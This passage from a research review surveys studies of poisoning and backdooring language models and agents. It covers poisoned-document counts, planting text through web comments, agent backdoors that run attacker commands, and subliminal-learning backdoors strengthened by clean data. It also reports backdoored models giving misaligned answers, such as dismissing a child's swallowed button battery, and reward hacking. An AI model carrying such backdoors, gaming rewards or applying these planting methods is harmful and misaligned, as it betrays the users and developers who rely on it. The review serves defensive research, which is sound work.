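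Earlier experiments by Wan and colleagues also gave mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. Their 3-billion-parameter model misjudged texts more than twice as often as their 770-million-parameter model. But when the aim was to make the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, performance dropped by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by only 25.0 points in an 11-billion-parameter model.

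*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of model size more cleanly, by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The backdoor made an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker. After further training on clean data, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of triggered prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% in the one with 4 billion. Larger models may have learned the backdoor more easily or retained it better through the later training.

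When Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same. Model size cannot explain this result. A more likely reason is that clean data rarely contradict what the poisoned documents teach about a rare trigger, so more clean text adds no competing examples, as in the counting model from the previous section.

The fine-tuning experiments with Llama had a similar structure. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the clean data consisted of harmless requests, which made up most of the data added as the dataset grew. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data weaken a backdoor only slightly, but not how a growing number of examples that teach the opposite behaviour would affect it.

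Another test by Souly and colleagues suggests that such examples have a much stronger effect. They took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from datasets of 10,000 mostly clean examples, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Part of the effect may be due to the examples coming at the end of training, but they also trained the models directly against the backdoor.

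Unrelated data can still matter if the model gradually forgets the backdoor. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and behaviour by one unit, and that each clean document weakens the link by a small fraction $\lambda$. If $k$ poisoned documents lie evenly spaced among $n$ clean ones, and the model forgets little between one and the next, the strength of the link at the end is about

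$$k\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda n}}{\lambda n}$$

When $\lambda n$ is small, the strength is close to $k$, so it depends on the number of poisoned documents. When $\lambda n$ is large, the strength is close to $(k/n)/\lambda$, so it depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the final strength is about 240 if the link takes ten times the length of the training run to lose half its strength, 180 if it takes one full run, and 36 if it takes a tenth of a run.

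The same attack could thus depend on the number of poisoned documents in one corpus and on their share of the data in a much larger one. The runs by Souly and colleagues are consistent with slow forgetting up to 260 billion tokens, but they cannot show where this stops. Real forgetting may also follow a different curve. In one Pythia run, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of further training, so the decline slowed over time.

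Dilution does occur for memorised text. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same passages inserted into both corpora. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the passages less well. A constant count is therefore not a general law of how language models learn from rare data. It also does not apply to average performance on ordinary text, which Halder and colleagues found to worsen as the poisoned share increased.

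In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a theory that explains only part of the result. They study a simple classifier and an attacker who adds a pattern of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one class and mislabels them. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features of its input, the strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength needed is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$. With the learned feature, cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times.

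In this theory, the trigger strength required still depends on the poisoned share, but much more weakly. The poisoned share fell by a factor of almost 22 between the smallest and largest models in the main pretraining runs, so the theory would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no drop in the attack's success. It is also unclear what strength would mean for a word or string, since the theory treats a trigger as a shift in numerical inputs.

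### Other behaviours need other numbers

Several later fine-tuning experiments also found thresholds, though at different numbers of poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, implanted a backdoor that makes a model agree to requests it would normally refuse. About 50 poisoned examples were enough in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an especially sharp threshold in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples and more than 90% of the time with 23. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the attack needed 15 or fewer.

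More complex behaviour can require many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to take a hidden harmful action alongside the one its user requested. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half the data were poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict it.

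Near that threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds had almost identical training losses, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A number of poisoned documents near the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee success in any particular run.

In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the harmful action, but the ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected whether it limited that action to triggered requests. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models took the action on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models did.

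The agents trained by Hu and colleagues are the closest test of whether 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes. Results with larger numbers of documents were uneven, as shown here for a trigger made of rare characters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts worked |
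|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Success rates do not follow either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The first three rows have the same number of poisoned documents but very different success rates. However, each row is a single run, and three runs of the largest model at a share of 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so much of the pattern may be noise. Hu and colleagues measured success after several stages of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured it during pretraining. The gap between 250 documents and tens of thousands may exist because the behaviour was harder to teach, because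 later training removed the backdoor, or both.

The number 250 thus comes from tests of one simple behaviour and one way of training. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about one twenty-third as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The study also tested it straight after pretraining, without the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Those stages can weaken planted influence considerably. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models with about a billion parameters kept less than 15% of it after fine-tuning.

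## Whether planted web text reaches a training corpus and survives later training

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training corpus. An attacker who plants text on the open web needs crawlers to collect it, filters to keep it, and its effect to survive later training.

### Early work on access and persistence

Most early poisoning research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. The team bought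 a few expired domains, served no pictures, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

In one experiment, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed how an image model trained on it classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. They found no evidence that anyone had poisoned the image datasets they checked. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let users check that an image has not changed. Hashes do not solve the problem for Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted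 original of each web page.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its hidden instructions, and the third made it favour one product or false fact over an alternative. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not leave the models measurably less safe after safety training, though its trigger often produced incoherent text.

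The gibberish attack clearly persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. With 100 billion tokens, these rates are 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues found a threshold within that range, between about 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, although Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues considered a poisoned share of 0.1% realistic because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison nearly 0.3% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share has since shrunk, and it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. This makes Wikipedia a much poorer target if an attack's success depends on the share of documents poisoned, but it hardly matters if success depends on their number, because 6.5% of Wikipedia is still far more than 250 articles.

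### From a public comment to the training corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI studied comments on other people's pages, a route that covers much more of the web. They estimated the probability that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page ends with that text in the training corpus. The estimate is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the success of the previous step.

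The page must have comments. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The comment must also remain when software converts the page to plain text. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers worked on stored copies of pages and replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. The text extraction tool used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the replacement comments.

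Finally, the page must pass the corpus filters. Rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, language filters let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the pages that passed both, so 5.5% passed all three. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the page it is on. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, and repeatedly revising the planted comments with an AI model's help did not significantly increase the pass rate.

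The probability for the whole chain is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, and only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have any.

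The estimate is optimistic for the attacker in some respects. A page with comments may no longer accept new ones, or may require an account. In the paper's larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use. If the attacker can use only those, the number of attempts needed rises to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments before a crawler returned, but this effect can't be measured from stored pages. Developers could also strip comments from pages before training, which is one of several defences based on where text comes from.

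The target of 250 comments is also uncertain, because the original poisoned documents were much longer than comments. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens. Matching the original 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments and more than 6 million attempts. Nobody has shown whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more at this length.

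The survival rates also apply to fluent questions and answers, whereas the 250-document result came from documents containing gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting preserved 65% of claims that one thing was better than another but only about 1% of gibberish attacks. Rewriting may therefore protect against some backdoors but leave ordinary propaganda in the training data.

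Some ways of adding text to a web page do not get it into a training corpus. The same team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. The researchers then ran that code on 10,000 pages and still found no advertiser-written text in the page itself.

### A planted preference before and after fine-tuning

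To see how such comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues reused the preference test from Zhang and colleagues. They planted short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault, in the training data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two answers that differ only in which company they favour. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

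The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. Each figure is an average over three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 before, 1.8 after | 9.5 before, 5.5 after | 18.6 before, 7.4 after |
| 150 million | 4.7 before, 3.1 after | 16.0 before, 5.3 after | 20.1 before, 5.6 after |
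| 260 million | 6.5 before, 4.2 after | 15.1 before, 2.9 after | 19.6 before, 4.9 after |
| 709 million | 11.1 before, 1.5 after | 17.6 before, 2.7 after | 20.7 before, 0.9 after |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 before, 2.3 after | 18.7 before, 3.3 after | 19.0 before, 2.6 after |

The paper gives the amount of poison only as a share of the training data, but its data also allow a rough test of whether the effect depends on that share or on the number of poisoned tokens. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the smallest model's data is about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% of the 709-million-parameter model's data is about 284,000. The comparison below, which is not in the paper, pairs models that trained on nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, although the poisoned share was ten times higher in the smaller model.

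| Poisoned tokens in each model | Models compared (parameters) | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million and 709 million | 9.5 and 11.1 | 5.5 and 1.5 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million and 1.3 billion | 16.0 and 11.2 | 5.3 and 2.3 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million and 709 million | 18.6 and 17.6 | 7.4 and 2.7 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million and 1.3 billion | 20.1 and 18.7 | 5.6 and 3.3 |

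Before fine-tuning, models trained on equal numbers of poisoned samples shifted by similar amounts, with a gap of less than two points in three of the four comparisons. Results were less similar when poisoned samples made up an equal but low share of the training data. At 0.001%, the 65-million-parameter model shifted by 3.0 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. At 0.1%, every model shifted by about 20 points, which looks like a ceiling, so those results give little evidence about whether the number or the share of poisoned samples determines the shift.

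This result is somewhat surprising because the preference has no rare trigger. A larger corpus contains more genuine text about Citroën and Renault, which should dilute the planted claims. Larger models may have learned more from each planted exchange, offsetting the dilution, or genuine comparisons of the two companies may have been too rare to matter. Model size and corpus size grew together, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Each pair of companies also had only 20 test comparisons, so score gaps of a few points may be noise.

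After fine-tuning, equal counts no longer gave equal shifts, and the smaller model in each pair kept a shift 1.7 to 3.7 times as large as the larger model's. Planted text without labels marking questions and answers would look more natural in a comment section, but after fine-tuning it had almost no effect on the two largest models, even at the highest dose.

These results are discouraging for an attacker using comments. The lowest dose for the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the estimated success rate, placing that many would take nearly 8 million attempts. After fine-tuning, that dose shifted the model's preference by 2.3 points.

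### A backdoor in agents that run commands

Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous backdoor through a longer training process. It made a command-line agent download and run an attacker's code. In the main experiments, the poison was about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining data.

All later training data were clean. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples covering command-line work, general assistance and safety. They then trained it on about 9,400 comparisons between two answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. They repeated the main experiments three times with different random seeds.

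They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that occurs in file paths on the target's machines, so a user could set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

The agent answered each test prompt 32 times. Pass@1 is the percentage of all answers that contain the attacker's command, which is the chance that a single attempt works. Pass@32 is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains it. The table shows averages over the three runs.

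| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 after pretraining | Pass@32 after fine-tuning | Pass@32 at the end | Pass@1 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
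| Rare characters | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 matters if an attacker gets many chances, for instance because thousands of agents read the same page. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, Pass@32 would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$. For the rare trigger in the largest model, $p$ is 1.8%, which would give a Pass@32 of 44%. The measured value was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a few prompts, where about one attempt in six worked.

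The attack's success rate rose after clean fine-tuning because a freshly pretrained model does not know the conversation format used in the test. The low rates after pretraining therefore do not mean that the model had learned little. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rates only modestly.

The large gap between the triggers may have more than one cause, because the comparison changed the task along with the trigger. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. The rare characters appeared alongside unrelated tasks, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

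How the poison presented the behaviour mattered even more. The figures above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison used example conversations instead, final Pass@32 in the largest model was 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but not a learned belief. With either kind of document, the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

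### Fewer documents, and count against share

The rare trigger's 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents in the largest model is a Pass@32 from a single run. Its Pass@1 was 0.07%, or seven successes in 10,000 attempts. The ordinary trigger was much stronger at the full dose, but with 2,500 documents its final Pass@32 was zero in both smaller models. Hu and colleagues did not test it with 2,500 documents in the largest model.

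The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the clearest case in which success followed neither the number of documents nor their share. Its single run with 50,000 documents reached 20.8% success with the rare trigger, while its three runs with ten times as many documents and four times the share reached only 0.3% to 9.4%. The difference may be due to chance.

The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens, about an eighth as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. A set of 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is the fairer comparison. At that dose the agent backdoor barely survived, if at all.

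### Why the two studies disagree about model size

Larger models ended up with less of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' study, but with a stronger backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study.

The disagreement is greater when the number of poisoned tokens is taken into account. All the agent models were trained on the same 100 million poisoned tokens. In the preference experiments, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, about 52 million compared with 2.6 million, and still retained less of the effect.

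The two studies' model sizes overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Within that range, the preference shift after fine-tuning in the main experiments rose slightly with model size at all three poison rates, for example from 0.9 to 2.6 points at 0.1%. Both studies would fit an effect that shrinks with size among very small models and grows with size among larger ones. But these increases are too small to be good evidence of that pattern, and the shift fell slightly with the other two text formats.

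Using Pass@32 does not explain the disagreement either, because Pass@1 also rose with model size. A more useful difference is that the preference test worked both before and after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% rate, every model had learned a preference of similar strength, so the test mainly measured how much of it each model lost. The smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. The agent experiments have no comparable starting point, so they measure only how much of the backdoor remained.

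Larger models could therefore forget more and still end up with a stronger backdoor. For example, a larger model that keeps a third as large a fraction as a smaller one would still have the stronger backdoor if it had initially learned it more than three times as strongly. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has measured how strongly the agents had learned the backdoor before fine-tuning.

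Clean training may also affect the behaviours differently. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers many kinds of questions, probably including comparisons between companies, but like other clean data, these conversations rarely contradict a backdoor. Larger models might be better both at learning the general behaviour from clean data and at retaining the backdoor. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

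Two other results suggest that model size may not reliably predict persistence. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived clean training in models up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. However, they spread their poison over 100 comparisons, with about 1 million tokens for each, while Graf and colleagues used 52 million for a single comparison in their largest model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned already backdoored agents on clean data. Attack success fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Later reinforcement learning left most of the remaining attack success in place.

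## When adding clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data usually weaken a backdoor or make little difference to it, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can also strengthen one. Poisoned examples that taught a model little or nothing by themselves produced a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. The name refers to the belief in homeopathy, a pseudoscience, that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

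### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's outputs, even though they are unrelated to the trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls and had the same base model.

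Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users with one first name. These lists were the poisoned items, and the name was the trigger. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A filter kept only lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked them ordinary questions, such as how they were today.

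The student never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 clean lists to the training data reduced the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%, but the student trained on this mix gave German answers to 72% of questions that included the trigger name and to none of the others.

The extra training steps that come with more data do not explain the result. The student still never answered in German when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones never produced more than 4% German answers, which also makes a shortage of data an unlikely explanation. Demonstrations of subliminal learning typically need tens of thousands of examples, so 100,000 lists would normally be enough. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute this need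 mainly to the noise in sampled text.

When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate of German answers had exceeded 90% with the names.

In another experiment, the training set stayed at 30,000 lists while the poisoned share varied. The rate of German answers was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rate again rose and then fell.

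Repeating data could substitute for adding distinct items. Ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists gave the 72% above, and a single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists gave 84%. In both cases, the student processed a poisoned list 50,000 times. A count of distinct items can therefore understate a contributor's weight if the developer repeats some of the data.

### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

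The effect does not require a teacher model. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird species with outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. Fine-tuning on such names can make a model talk like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for prompts with other names stayed low.

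A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 77.3% with the same data. When the researchers cut the poisoned examples to 100 but kept the total number of examples and steps the same, it reached only 7.7%, so the clean examples alone had not produced the persona. The AI judge that scored these answers was lenient. A human rater found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of a sample of answers the judge had counted. The true rates are probably well below 70%, but the rise is too large for the judge's leniency to explain.

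The third experiment involved reward hacking, or gaming the stated measure of success instead of doing the task well. Some developers try to contain it with inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. Clarke and colleagues used such an instruction as the trigger. Their clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction.

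Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced all but 194 of the poisoned ones, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation instruction and 4.5% under the ordinary one. The misaligned answers included telling a user that a child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine. So 194 poisoned examples produced a higher rate of misaligned answers than 970 did, in the same number of training steps. The increase is modest, though, and the researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which raises the rates slightly.

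The last experiment used a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, none with the patch. When tested on these four digits with the patch added, the network mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. This rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, but fell to 6.2% when they instead added the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

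When trained on the poisoned images without the clean ones, the classifier labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to label these digits as 7, which didn't require learning anything about the patch.

### A regression model of the effect

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which of them the trait depends on. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which is evidence that the trait depends on the trigger. Similarly, if someone gets a headache whenever they drink coffee with milk, a few cups of black coffee without a headache suggest that the milk is to blame.

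Clarke and colleagues turn this idea into a regression. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of it that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the student chooses these two numbers to minimise

$$n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

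The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean examples, which contain none of the trait. The effect of the clean examples depends on $q$, which is 1 if they involve the same task as the poison and 0 if they are unrelated. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. They work like $a$ extra examples of the task alone and $c$ extra examples of the trigger alone, all without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name, so it can attach the trait to the task with a smaller adjustment.

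At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}} = n_p(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})$$

Solving for $L=b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, yields

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The term $c/n_p$ reflects how hard it is for the model to learn about the trigger, and only more poisoned examples reduce it. The term $c/(a+q\,n_c)$ reflects the competing explanation that the task causes the trait, and this term shrinks as matching clean data are added.

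Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is $1+0.3+30$, so $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q=1$) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to about 0.76. The table gives $L$ for other combinations.

| Poisoned examples | No clean examples | 5,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
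|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

$L$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. This limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.03 for 50. The model's only assumption about the rate of German answers is that it rises with $L$, so these values are not predictions of that rate.

According to the formula, unrelated clean data ($q=0$) should have no effect. When general instruction data replaced the matching clean data, the model gave no German answers and almost never adopted the 19th-century persona. Mixing general data with the matching data weakened the German backdoor but did not remove it. In the bird experiment, the closest match worked best: clean data with the modern names of the same birds produced the persona more often than clean data naming other birds. In the reward-hacking experiment,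 however, one general instruction dataset raised misalignment to 9.7%, so a loose match can sometimes be enough.

Activations measured in two of the German students also fit the explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning works mainly by shifting the student's internal activations in one direction. Clarke and colleagues measured how far the activations shifted in the direction that a German instruction produces. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for other names, too little to change the language of the answers. In the student that also trained on clean lists, the shift was 600 units for the trigger name and close to zero for other names.

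The formula also wrongly implies that no number of poisoned examples can teach the backdoor without clean ones. Gemma learned it from 50,000 or more poisoned examples alone. Another wrong implication is that adding more examples of both kinds always strengthens the backdoor. In an experiment with number lists from a misaligned teacher, 70% of answers to the trigger name were misaligned after training on about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, but only 26% were misaligned after training on 150,000 of each.

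### How far the effect extends

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it answered in German. It never did so with 400, and did so 18% of the time with 500. This minimum applies to batches of 128 examples. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 poisoned lists had no effect, even though training took more steps.

Too much clean data could also reverse the gain. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, when there was on average only one poisoned list for every three batches. The limit is not sharp, because 1,500 poisoned lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at about one for every two batches. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would usually be spread much more thinly, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

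The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters, all nine runs learned the German backdoor, but six later lost it completely. The effect therefore does not depend on LoRA, though it may be less stable without it. The digit classifier, which used neither LoRA nor subliminal learning, is further evidence that the effect is not limited to either.

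Poisoning with risky financial advice alone made Qwen3-8B misaligned, and Clarke and colleagues found no case in which this misalignment required clean data.

### Influence that depends on everyone else's data

Suppose one person contributes the 5,000 poisoned lists and another contributes the 100,000 clean ones. A model trained on either contribution alone never answers in German, but a model trained on both does for 72% of triggered questions. If influence were additive, the two contributions would also have no effect together.

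The attacker's average pointwise influence on triggered questions is zero without the honest contributor's data and at least 0.72 with it. A proportional bound would limit someone with 4.8% of the data to 0.048. The honest contributor's influence is also at least 0.72, because the German answers disappear without the clean lists. The two influences add up to more than 1, the most that both contributions together could change the answers. Adding up individual contributors' influences therefore does not give the influence of the group, which also complicates audits.

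If the number of poisoned items needed stays nearly constant, as Souly and colleagues found, a larger dataset gives little protection. In the German experiment, a larger dataset was harmful, at least until the poison became too diluted. The outcome depends on what the added data contain. An earlier subliminal learning experiment, cited by Clarke and colleagues, had no trigger, so clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones. Taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect.

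The source of the clean data can also matter. The student's misalignment on triggered prompts peaked at 74.6% when the misaligned teacher also wrote the clean lists, compared with 33.6% when the original model wrote them. Several attackers can benefit from the same clean data. One student learned five backdoors at once, each with its own trigger name and language, from 3,000 poisoned lists per language and 30,000 shared clean ones.

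Removing data can increase a contributor's influence too. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants training examples that together have almost no effect, then asks the developer to delete some of them, which activates the rest.

This can happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one specialist has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger while the other specialists supply the clean data. The combined model might then show the trait only in that subject area.

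## Poisoned human feedback

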